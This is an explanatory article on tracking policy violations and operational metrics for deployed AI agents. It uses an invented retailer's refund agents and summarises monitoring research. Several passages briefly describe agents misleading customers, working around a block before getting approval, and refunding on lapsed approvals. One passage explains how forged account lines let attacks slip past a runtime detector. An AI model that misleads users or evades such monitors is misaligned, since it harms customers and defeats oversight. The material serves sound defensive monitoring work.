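# Violation tracking and operational statistics for deployed AI agents

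## What an oversight team can observe of an agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running code, looking up a customer's order, sending a message or moving money. An organisation that uses agents needs people who answer for how the agents behave. These people are its oversight team, whatever department they work in. They can't read every conversation, so they work from data that the agents and the systems around them leave behind. Violation tracking uses this data to find, record and follow up actions that break a rule. Operational statistics are running figures, drawn from the same data, on how much the agents do, how long it takes, how often something fails and whether the monitoring itself was working.

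*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

### A retailer's refund agents

Consider a retailer, invented along with all its figures, whose agents handle refund requests. Each request opens a session, which is all the work an agent does on one conversation. Within a session the agent makes tool calls, each of them one request to use one tool with stated arguments, such as an amount and a card number. The fleet handles 20,000 sessions and 240,000 tool calls a day, or twelve calls per session on average. It works under four rules:

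1. A refund above $200 needs a person's approval.
2. A refund goes only to the customer whose order the agent looked up in the same session.
3. An approval lapses ten minutes after the person grants it.
4. The agent must not mislead a customer.

A policy is a stated rule on what an agent may do. Each policy has an identifier and a version so that a later reader knows which wording applied on a given day. Researchers already test agents against similar rules. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from the support desk of an online shop. In one, a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer without approval from Finance. In another, the agent must choose the right account from two that look alike.

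### One session from request to finish

Suppose a customer writes at 14:02 that a $260 coffee machine arrived broken. The table follows the session and omits a few routine steps.

| Time | Event | What a record of it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Customer's request | The message, a session identifier |
| 14:02 | Model call | The text that went to the model, its output, the model's version, the duration |
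| 14:03 | Tool call: look up the order | The order number and, in the result, the customer, the price and the payment card |
| 14:05 | Human approval | The supervisor's name, the amount, the time of the decision |
| 14:19 | Tool call: issue the refund | The amount, the card, the approval number |
| 14:19 | Policy check | The rules and versions that the check applied, the verdict |
| 14:19 | Result | "Success" and a payment reference |
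| 14:19 | Change in the outside system | A $260 entry in the payment company's ledger |
| 14:20 | Reply to the customer | The final message |

The agent waited from 14:05 to 14:19 for the customer to confirm the card, and the approval lapsed at 14:15. The policy check found an approval number and let the call through because it was not programmed to compare the times.

Software can capture these events from inside the program that runs the agent, where it can record which session and step each event belongs to. It can also capture them at the boundary, for instance at a gateway that every tool call must pass, where it also catches activity that the agent's own program fails to log. Wang and colleagues find that most approaches record from inside and only a few combine the two. Records from the boundary usually lack the agent's context, so someone has to match them to sessions afterwards.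 The retailer likewise has to match its records to the payment company's ledger. "Success" is only the tool's report that the money moved, and the payment reference links that report to the ledger entry.

According to Anthropic's reference page *Monitoring*, its coding agent Claude Code covers most of these points. It emits an event each time a user submits a prompt, a request to the model succeeds, a tool call is permitted or rejected, or a tool finishes. Events triggered by the same prompt share an identifier. A permission event also records whether the decision came from the configuration, a hook (a check that the organisation adds) or a person.

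Some of Claude Code's defaults would mislead a team that had not read the documentation. A rejected tool call produces a permission event but no result event, so counting only results misses every attempt that a check stopped. When the model refuses a request, the refusal arrives as a successful response and triggers no error event; Claude Code logs it separately. Logging of tool call arguments is off by default.

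That last setting matters most for the retailer. Without arguments, its log would show that the refund tool ran at 14:19, but not how much money went to which card. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem by giving a check on a record three possible results: the action complied with the policy, the action violated it, or the question is undecidable from the record. If a field that the policy depends on is missing from every relevant step, the result is undecidable, however many other events the log holds. The ten-minute rule, for example, can't be checked unless the log has the times of both the approval and the refund.

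Nian and colleagues report that traces often omit approvals, retries and handovers between agents, or represent them poorly. They describe an agent that drafts an email, is blocked, changes the wording and then gets a person's approval. If the record holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent worked around a block. Wang and colleagues likewise find that fewer logging approaches record permissions than record inputs and results. They say this is because inputs and results can often be read directly from the running program, whereas someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action.

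*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) limits its monitors to messages, tool calls and tool results, and treats everything inside the model as unobserved. Some products log reasoning that the model writes out, but the retailer can do much of its monitoring without it because the four refund rules concern what the agent does and tells people.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Operational data comes as logs, metrics and traces, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) finds that most monitoring tools for agents collect all three. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data, defines a log as a recording of an event, a metric as a measurement captured while the software runs, and a trace as the path of a request through an application.

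For the refund agents, a log entry might read `14:19:07 issue_refund amount=260 approval=A-5531 result=success`. It is a complete account of one event and contains nothing about the events around it. A trace supplies the connections. It is the linked, time-ordered record of one session's model calls, tool calls and results, each with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the step that caused it. Only with the session laid out in this way does the fourteen-minute gap between approval and refund become easy to see. (Standards for these records are still settling: OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give agent traces a field for the conversation and none for a policy decision.)

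Metrics are numbers that don't preserve the details of individual sessions. The *Metric types* documentation for Prometheus, a widely used metrics system, defines the three kinds that matter here.

A counter only goes up, except when the program restarts and it resets to zero. If the fleet's tool-call counter is at 1,200,000 one midnight and 1,440,000 the next, the agents made 240,000 calls in between.

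A gauge can go up or down. For example, the number of refunds waiting for a supervisor might be nine at noon and three an hour later.

A histogram sorts measurements into ranges, or buckets, and counts how many fall into each. The retailer could use one for the age of an approval at the moment the refund runs. Prometheus makes the buckets cumulative, so each one includes everything below it. Suppose that on one day 1,000 approved refunds produce these counts:

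| Age of the approval | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 620 |
| Up to 5 minutes | 930 |
| Up to 10 minutes | 988 |
| Any age | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 refunds, 988 ran on a current approval and the other twelve ran on a lapsed one. The histogram doesn't show which twelve, so the team has to find them in the traces. The histogram also omits refunds that ran with no approval at all, which is a worse breach, because they have no approval age to plot.

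In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an engineering team that runs agents in production describes how it uses its data. It bases alerts on metrics because traces are too detailed for that purpose, and it uses traces for debugging, which requires more detail than metrics provide. It also keeps a separate append-only record of every tool call and governance decision so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

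### Policy, flag, violation and incident

People often use these four words loosely, and the loose use ends in wrong numbers. The coffee machine refund is enough to separate them.

The policy is the ten-minute rule. It existed before the session began and would exist if no agent ever broke it.

That night a short program compares the time of each approval with the time of its refund and reports the 14:19 call. The program is a detector, which is anything that classifies an action as a policy violation, whether a coded rule, a model acting as reviewer, or a person. Its report is called a flag, and it can be wrong. If the approval system's clock ran five minutes slow, the supervisor really approved the refund at 14:10, the approval was nine minutes old, and the flag is a false alarm. So a reviewer opens the trace, checks the clocks, and records an outcome, called the flag's disposition. Here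 the clocks agree and the reviewer confirms the flag.

The violation is the refund, which happened at 14:19 whether or not a detector noticed. It was a completed violation because the money moved. An attempted violation is stopped before anything changes. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example in which a customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although they paid for the order with a gift card. A generic check passes because the Mastercard is a valid payment method on the customer's profile. A rule written for refunds reads the order's payment history and blocks the call, and the agent then sends the money to the gift card. If the retailer added such cases to the completed ones, its total would mix cases where safeguards worked with refunds that should never have gone out.

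An incident is one or more violations serious enough to need a coordinated response. One late refund for the right amount to the right customer hardly qualifies. Twelve late refunds in a day would qualify, because they suggest that the check never compares times. The retailer might then suspend refunds above $200, repair the check and search earlier days for more late refunds. Each organisation decides where to set the threshold, preferably before an incident occurs.

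### Why ordinary service monitoring is not enough

Companies have monitored software services for decades, usually checking whether the service is up, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors. The 14:19 session passes all three checks. The post for CNCF adds questions about agents that a dashboard of these checks cannot answer, such as why an agent called the same tool repeatedly and whether it did what it said it did.

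*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this gap a silent policy violation, meaning a valid call that changes something, raises no error and breaks a policy. Its example is an airline's cancellation tool that checks whether a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. If the tool enforced the fare rules, the same call would fail with an error and change nothing. Whether a violation raises an error therefore depends on which rules the tool itself enforces. The retailer's refund tool checks that an approval number is present but doesn't check its age, so the violation raised no error.

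Success at the task can hide attempted violations too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran agents through simulated customer-service tasks, with a policy check that could block tool calls before they ran. In the retail tasks, the check denied 153 calls across 131 of 1,368 trials, and 24 of the denials concerned where a refund should go. The agents still completed the task in 108 of those 131 trials. A team that tracked only task completion would have counted all 108 as successes and missed the denied calls, so rule compliance needs a separate measurement. Because the trials were simulated and the check stopped the calls, these figures don't measure how often real agents complete a forbidden refund.

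The rule against misleading customers is the hardest case for service monitoring because an agent can break it without making any tool call. In one refund task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a wrong reply claims that the agent passed the request to Finance. The trace contains no such handover, so someone has to read the message and the trace together to discover that the claim is false. In another task, the operator's instructions tell the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that Finance has the request. An agent that follows these instructions misleads the customer, but the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

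### Four questions for the data

Nian and colleagues begin with three questions that follow any complaint about an agent: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Establishing responsibility depends partly on good records, such as which agent made the call and who approved it. An oversight team also has to account for its own work, so it must answer a fourth question about whether anyone was watching.

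An oversight team can observe what an agent did through its sessions, tool calls, results and changes in outside systems. In the coffee machine case, the agent issued a $260 refund at 14:19, on an approval from 14:05.

To identify which actions broke a rule, an oversight team needs a policy, a detector and a record with the necessary fields. Different kinds of policy need different detectors, since judging whether a message is misleading is harder than comparing two times.

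Teams can easily overlook whether monitoring was running, because a day without flags looks the same whether the agents behaved or the detector was down. The data must therefore show that the check ran, and on what share of the actions. Anthropic's monitoring page for Cowork, another of its agent products, describes a useful way to record this. When an automatic classifier decides on a tool call, the event can record "allow", "block", "no_verdict" for a check that ran without a usable answer, or "unavailable" for a check that could not run or finish. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases. If the log held only "accept" and "reject", a call the classifier judged and blocked would look the same as one it never judged.

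"Who acted" means who responded to the violation by reviewing the flag, suspending the refunds or repairing the check, and when they did so. Most of this happens outside the agent's session and won't appear in the agent's own logs, so the team has to record it separately. Even decisions inside the session can be hard to trace. According to Anthropic, a decision in Claude Code's events with the source "config" may come from any of several settings, and the event does not identify which. The same label also covers cases in which the permission request itself failed. The team can therefore tell from the event that nobody clicked "yes" at that moment, but not whether anyone had ever decided to allow the call.

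## Counting what agents do

The simplest figures an oversight team keeps are the total numbers of sessions the agents handled, tool calls they made, and calls that failed. These totals are of little use for judging whether the agents behaved well, but the team needs them to interpret violation counts, because twelve violations in 240,000 calls are a different problem from twelve in 2,400.

### From one tool call to a rate

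Take the refund at 14:19. Instrumentation, meaning code that wraps a tool in order to record its use, opens a span when the agent requests the refund and closes it when the tool returns. A span is the record of one timed step in a trace. With attribute names from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for generative AI, the span might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
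| Start and end | 14:19:07.2 and 14:19:08.0 |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_7f31` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Amount, card, approval number |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Payment reference |
| `error.type` | Absent, because the call succeeded |

The spans for an agent's run and its model calls include the session's identifier, `gen_ai.conversation.id`. Finding a tool call's session requires following the trace up to the agent's span.

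When the span closes, the program also adds one to a counter, which the retailer might name `agent_tool_calls_total{tool="issue_refund", result="success"}`. The items in braces are labels, and the program keeps a separate count for every combination of label values. The counter holds only its current value, so a metrics server such as Prometheus reads it at regular intervals and stores each value with the time. The server calculates a rate by dividing the increase between two readings by the number of seconds between them.

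Suppose the retailer runs its agents in four processes, each handling about 2,500 calls an hour, and one process restarts at 10:38. To keep the table short, the readings are fifteen minutes apart.

| Reading | Counter | Calls since the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 41,200 | |
| 10:15 | 41,830 | 630 |
| 10:30 | 42,450 | 620 |
| 10:45 | 270 | 270 |
| 11:00 | 890 | 620 |

Subtracting the first reading from the last gives −40,310 calls, which is impossible. Prometheus avoids this by treating any drop as a restart from zero. When a reading is lower than the previous one, it adds the whole new reading; otherwise, it adds the difference. The total is 630 + 620 + 270 + 620 = 2,140 calls, or 0.59 a second.

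That figure is still too low, because the process handled about 330 calls between 10:30 and 10:38 and the restart erased them from the counter before the next reading. The true total was closer to 2,470. Readings every fifteen seconds would have limited the loss to about ten calls at most.

The server also has to compute the rise for each process before adding the results. If all four processes stood at 42,450 at 10:30, their sum was 169,800. At 10:45 three of them stood at 43,070 and the restarted one at 270, for a sum of 129,480. Software that adds the counters first treats the drop in the sum as a restart of all four processes and reports 129,480 calls in 15 minutes. Computing the rise for each process first gives 2,130, which misses only the 330 or so calls that the restart wiped from the counter. The sample query in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and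 MCP Tools* follows this order, with the rate inside the sum.

Restarts do the most harm to counters of rare events. Suppose a process has counted three refunds without an approval when it restarts, and it counts five more before the next reading. The server reads three followed by five and reports two new cases instead of five. Events can also be missed without a restart, because many programs create a labelled counter only when its first event occurs. The first value the server reads is then 1, and with no earlier value for comparison, it computes a rise of zero. The retailer can avoid this by having each program publish every expected combination of labels at zero when it starts. Prometheus also extrapolates its estimate to cover the full time window, so it can report 2.1 refunds. For anything rare or serious, the team should count the stored records and use the counter for the trend.

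Counts of stored records can understate or overstate what agents did. Many teams store only a sample of their traces. Engineers writing for CNCF send traces in the background so that the tracing system never delays tools, and they accept losing data when that system is down and the agents keep running. The count of stored spans would then fall even though activity had not. Calls can also be counted twice. When an agent reaches a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers, the agent's side and the server's side can each record a span for the same call. Counting every span named `tools/call` would then roughly double the total.

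Instrumentation inside the refund tool also misses calls that a policy check blocks, just as Claude Code's result events do. To catch them, the retailer can count each request when the agent makes it and each outcome when the call ends. If agents request 240,000 calls in one day, 239,200 finish and a check blocks 700, the other 100 are either still running or missing from the data.

### What OpenTelemetry defines

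With standard names, data from a refund agent built on one framework and a delivery agent built on another can appear in the same chart. OpenTelemetry calls its names semantic conventions, and those for agents cover creating an agent, invoking it, running a fixed workflow and executing a tool. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry began in version 1.41 to require that the tool span's name include the tool's name, and it separated agents that run on a remote service from those that run inside the calling program.

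OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* includes histograms of how long each model operation takes and how many tokens it uses. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.) OpenTelemetry has four more duration metrics for MCP, covering operations and sessions on both the agent's side and the server's. A histogram also keeps a running count of its measurements, so a team that records the duration of every tool call also gets the number of calls.

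OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry. The repository now also defines metrics for agents, workflows and tools. The conventions are not final, as the repository has the status "Development" and had no official release by 21 August.

An oversight team will notice this mainly through renamed fields. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing instrumentation should keep emitting the old names until someone opts in to the new ones, so a fleet built over two years may emit both. A chart that filters on the new name then omits the older agents. *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) warns that a dashboard can lose data this way without raising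 an error. It recommends converting all names to one version on export and regularly checking how much of the data the dashboard includes.

To make a framework follow the conventions, engineers have to find the places in its code where they can attach instrumentation, map its operations to the standard names, test the output, and repeat the work when the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial time for each framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code.

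The full list of standard attributes, like the part for agent traces, has no field for the rule that a policy check applied, the rule's version, the verdict, or the person who approved the call. The closest are the `gen_ai.evaluation` fields, which hold the name of the quality being evaluated (such as relevance), a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The retailer could use them to record a model's judgement that a reply was misleading. But they have no standard place to record that a check blocked a $260 refund under version 3 of the approval rule, so the retailer has to add its own fields and keep their names consistent across its agents.

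### Counters worth keeping

| Counter | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sessions started and ended | How much work arrived, and did the agents finish it? |
| Tool calls by tool and result | Which tools do the agents use, and how often does each succeed, fail or get blocked? |
| Identical consecutive calls | Are agents stuck? |
| Tokens and cost | What does the work consume, and has that changed? |
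| Duration of turns and sessions | How long do agents work before they stop, and how long do customers wait? |
| Irreversible actions | How often do agents do something nobody can undo? |
| Approvals requested, granted, refused and expired | How often does a rule call for a person's decision, and what happens then? |
| Human interruptions | How often does a person stop an agent at work? |
| Stops made by the agent | How often does an agent pause to ask, and why? |

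Some of these take more care than their names suggest.

To count identical consecutive calls, the program compares each tool call with the previous one in the same session and adds one if both the tool and the arguments match. Five lookups of order 881 in a row add four. The program should first remove arguments that change every time, such as a timestamp, or it will never find a match. Some repeats are legitimate, as when an agent checks every minute whether a payment has cleared. An agent that alternates between two lookups for an hour adds nothing to the count, so the team also needs a limit on total calls per session. CNCF's engineers block identical consecutive calls before they run and cap the number of calls to each tool, because a tight loop can exhaust a budget before an alert reaches anyone. The retailer should count the repeats it blocks. Otherwise the count falls to zero once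 blocking starts, and the team can't tell whether agents still get stuck.

Loops are expensive because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose the first model call sends 2,000 tokens and each lookup adds 500. After *n* model calls, the agent has sent a total of 2,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, or 135,000 after 20 calls and 470,000 after 40. The total grows quadratically when each step adds a fixed number of tokens, although the CNCF post calls this kind of growth geometric. This growth explains why the same engineers treat cost as their earliest warning and compare each session's cost with that agent's recent average.

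Calculating cost from token counts requires knowing what each count includes. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the input count includes tokens that the provider had already stored from an earlier call, and providers typically charge less for those. Suppose ordinary input costs $2 per million tokens and stored input $0.20. A call with 3,000 input tokens, 2,400 of them stored, costs $0.00168. Charging all 3,000 at the full price gives $0.006, more than three times too much. The output count should already include the tokens that a model spends on reasoning, so adding the separate reasoning count charges for them twice. Under the conventions, instrumentation that can't easily obtain a token count should leave it out, so missing data can make costs look lower than they are.

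The retailer should time the agent's turns separately from the waits for customers and supervisors. The coffee machine session lasted eighteen minutes, but the agent spent fourteen of them waiting for a customer to confirm a card. If the retailer records only session length, it can't tell whether the agent or the customer was slow.

Counting irreversible actions requires a list, made in advance, of tools whose effects nobody can undo. A tool's name may not be enough to classify an action. The same email tool can save a draft or send a message, so the program has to check the call's arguments before increasing a counter.

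### Why session identifiers make bad labels

The metrics server stores a separate series of readings for every combination of label values that occurs, so the number of series grows with a label's cardinality, the number of distinct values it can take. Adding the session identifier as a label on the tool-call counter would show which session caused a spike, but it would also create at least one new series for every session that calls a tool.

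If the retailer has 12 tools, 5 possible results and 4 processes, the counter produces at most 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 series, however many calls the agents make. Adding the session identifier as a label creates new series for every session. With 20,000 new sessions a day, and five combinations of tool and result among the twelve calls in a typical session, the server has to create 100,000 new series a day, or three million a month. Almost all of them stop changing within minutes. If no session repeated a combination, the retailer would have one series for every tool call, which is an inefficient way to keep a log. CNCF's engineers warn that using session identifiers as labels can crash the metrics server.

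Histograms multiply the cost. Greptime lists fourteen recommended bucket boundaries for token use. In Prometheus's classic format these make fifteen buckets, plus a count and a sum, or seventeen series for each combination of labels. The retailer's 240 combinations would become 4,080, which is still manageable. (The buckets are also coarse, since each boundary is four times the one below it. A 95th percentile that the server estimates at 3,000 tokens could really be anywhere from 1,024 to 4,096.)

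Tool names, agent names, results and policy identifiers make safe labels because each has a short, known list of values, unlike customer numbers, refund amounts and full error messages. This is why OpenTelemetry calls for a short category, such as "timeout", in `error.type`. Tool names are safe only while somebody controls the list; if users can connect their own tools, the retailer should group the unknown ones under "other". The session identifier belongs in the trace, where the team can use the tool and time of a spike in the counter to find the sessions.

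### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports such counts across a very large number of users. It draws on data from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run Claude models in their own products, and from Claude Code. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API. It had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so it analysed each call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came with it. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but it is only one product and people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

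Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and early January 2026, then declined somewhat. A team that tracked only the median would have missed this change. The retailer could track the same percentile. At three turns per session, it would have 60,000 turns a day, and the 60 above the 99.9th percentile would be few enough for people to read.

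The long turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious work. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, since a faster model or an agent that splits work among several helpers finishes the same job sooner.

Anthropic also measured how people supervised Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

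This is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting. Users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day by publication. They might have approved actions automatically from the start. A team would have to follow the same users over time to tell whether people change with experience or whether heavy users were different to begin with.

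The reasons for stopping are as useful as the number of stops. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to get approval before acting in 11% of cases. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Another 7% had received enough help to carry on alone. Counting interruptions without their reasons therefore mixes faults with ordinary work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These counts don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

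Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is needed to interpret the drop in interventions, because fewer interventions alone could equally mean that people had stopped paying attention.

For the API, Anthropic reports three shares of the sampled tool calls:

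| Property, as Claude judged it | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could validate its work, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, because customers may have people reviewing the agent's work in ways that API traffic doesn't show. Claude also could not tell real actions from tests, and some of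 the riskiest-looking calls, such as stealing credentials, were probably security evaluations.

The shares also depend on the sampling, because Anthropic sampled tool calls, and an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes few. If one coding task takes 200 calls and one refund session takes 12, the coding task supplies 94% of the calls although it is only one of the two tasks. If a person supervised only the refund, human involvement would be 6% by calls and 50% by tasks. In Anthropic's sample, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls.

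For the same reason, the 0.8% figure is not a suitable norm for other deployments. If the retailer's agents sent one confirmation email per session, those emails alone would make up 20,000 of its 240,000 daily calls, or 8.3%.

A later report from Anthropic extends the Claude Code data to April 2026, with about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. It examines how people use the agent and whether those without coding experience can direct it through complex work. It reports average use of 20 hours a week. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to describing the range of users than to tracking how one person's supervision changes.

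### Why a call total measures neither autonomy nor risk

A rise from 240,000 to 300,000 tool calls a day might mean more customers, a slower way of doing the same work, or a loop, so it doesn't show that the agents became more independent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. The retailer's agent could make the same twelve calls with a supervisor approving each one or reading a summary the next day, and it would be much more autonomous in the second case.

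Risk is just as loosely tied to volume. One refund to a stranger's card does more damage than forty order lookups. Even the same call can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it touches. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the example of a command that runs a script, where the risk depends on what the script contains. Its classifier can open the file before deciding whether to let the command run, but safe and unsafe runs look the same in a count of commands.

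More autonomous actions aren't necessarily riskier either. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated groups of similar API calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. Anthropic offers the scores only for comparing actions with one another, but they show why the retailer needs separate counts for calls to its riskiest tools and for calls that ran without a person's decision.

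### What an approval count can show

An approval counter rises whenever the software receives a "yes", whether from a person who read the request, a person who clicked without reading it, or a setting that approves requests automatically. The retailer should at least count automatic approvals separately from human ones.

The timing of human approvals helps a little in judging how carefully requests were reviewed. If a supervisor grants 300 refunds between 16:40 and 17:00, each took four seconds on average, hardly long enough to open the order. A long delay doesn't establish that the supervisor was careful, because the request may have waited in a queue for nine minutes and received two seconds of attention. CNCF's engineers track approval delay to find agents stuck waiting for an answer. To learn about attention, the retailer would have to record when the supervisor opened the request and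 whether they looked at the order behind it, though these records would show only what was on the screen.

The share of refusals is ambiguous too. A day with 1,000 approvals and no refusals could mean that the agents asked only for proper refunds or that the supervisors approved everything. To find out which, the retailer can slip in a few test requests that a careful supervisor would refuse, with the payment disabled, and count how many the supervisors approve.

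Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. It argues that they add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. Its own interruption figures only partly support this. Experienced users stepped in during about 9% of turns. In the other 91%, they may have watched closely and found nothing to correct, or they may not have been watching.

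## Deciding that a policy was violated

Counting violations requires judgement, unlike counting tool calls, because a detector must first compare an action with a policy. Some of these comparisons are much harder than others. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts policies into four classes, according to whether the verdict depends on the current call, earlier events, elapsed time or the meaning of text. The retailer has one rule in each class.

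### Rules about the current call

The simplest detector for the approval rule checks only two arguments of the refund call, flagging the call if the amount exceeds $200 and the approval field is empty. It can run before the payment without a noticeable delay, and it always gives the same result for the same arguments.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a check of this type. Cedar is a language for access rules. In AWS's example, only a user called John may issue refunds, up to a limit. The engine tests each policy separately against the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments. It allows a call if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does, and it denies all other calls.

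The retailer's detector can't check whether approval A-5531 exists, whether the supervisor gave it for this refund, or whether the agent has used it before. It also misses an agent that splits a $260 refund into two of $130, since each call is under the limit. To apply the limit to a whole order, the detector would need the order's earlier refunds as well as the current call.

Even a simple rule can be coded incorrectly. AWS states its refund limit as "$500 or less", but the sample code tests for an amount below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the stated rule permits.

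### Rules that depend on earlier events

A refund may go only to the customer whose order the agent looked up in the same session. The refund call contains a card number but not the lookup results, so the detector also needs those results and a way to match the card number in the call with the one in the results.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, measures how much this kind of history helps. The researchers wrote rules in a formal logic that can express what happened earlier, to which object and how long ago. They ran no agents themselves, but checked recorded sessions with MonPoly, an existing program that tests logs against such rules. The recordings came from three public benchmarks: AgentDojo, where text planted in emails and files is meant to hijack an agent; STAC, with 483 attacks built from chains of tool calls that each look harmless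 alone; and R-Judge, with 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

Five general rules required approval before the agent deleted something, disabled a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a setting. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22% to 38%, because there were so few harmless runs.

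The false flags occurred because an AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and never gets another turn, so the recordings contain no approvals. The rules therefore flagged every payment and every email. In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Other recordings of agents can include approvals. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything, the researchers found a user's permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 sessions.

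They also tested a rule much closer to the retailer's. It flags a payment only if the payee never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This rule falsely flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44% with the general payment rule, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement held when the researchers pooled 700 runs from many models.

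However, an attacker can forge this history. The detector accepted any line formatted like an account record, so the researchers planted a line naming the attacker's account, and 94% of the flagged banking runs then passed. They fixed this by making the detector accept a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent itself had made. After the fix, none of the planted lines worked, and neither detection nor false flags changed. An attacker who controls the lookup tool would still get through. The retailer should compare the card with the result of the lookup call, never with text in the customer's messages.

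Detectors of this kind can't check whether the agent looked up the right order. If the agent opens a stranger's order and refunds the stranger, the card matches and the detector finds no violation.

Running such checks takes little time and memory. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events a second with no more than 14 MB of memory, so it would check the retailer's 240,000 daily calls in about five seconds. Most of the work is specifying what each tool does. The researchers sorted tools by keywords in their names, and "ack", which they meant for acknowledgements, also matched `invite_user_to_slack`. As a result, an invitation to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later flag in the run. Correcting this and a similar fault with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

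### Rules with a time limit

In MonPoly's notation, with times in minutes, a breach of the ten-minute rule looks roughly like this:

`refund(a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,10] approval(a))`

The formula matches when a refund uses approval *a* and nobody granted *a* within the previous ten minutes. It matches the coffee machine refund, which ran fourteen minutes after its approval.

To check whether a refund ran within ten minutes of its approval, the detector needs the times of both events, an identifier that links them, and clocks that agree. If the clocks may differ by a minute, the detector can't determine whether a refund recorded ten and a half minutes after its approval violated the policy. The policy must also specify whether the refund has to start or finish within the ten minutes. The start is the better choice because the finish time isn't known yet when a check runs before the refund.

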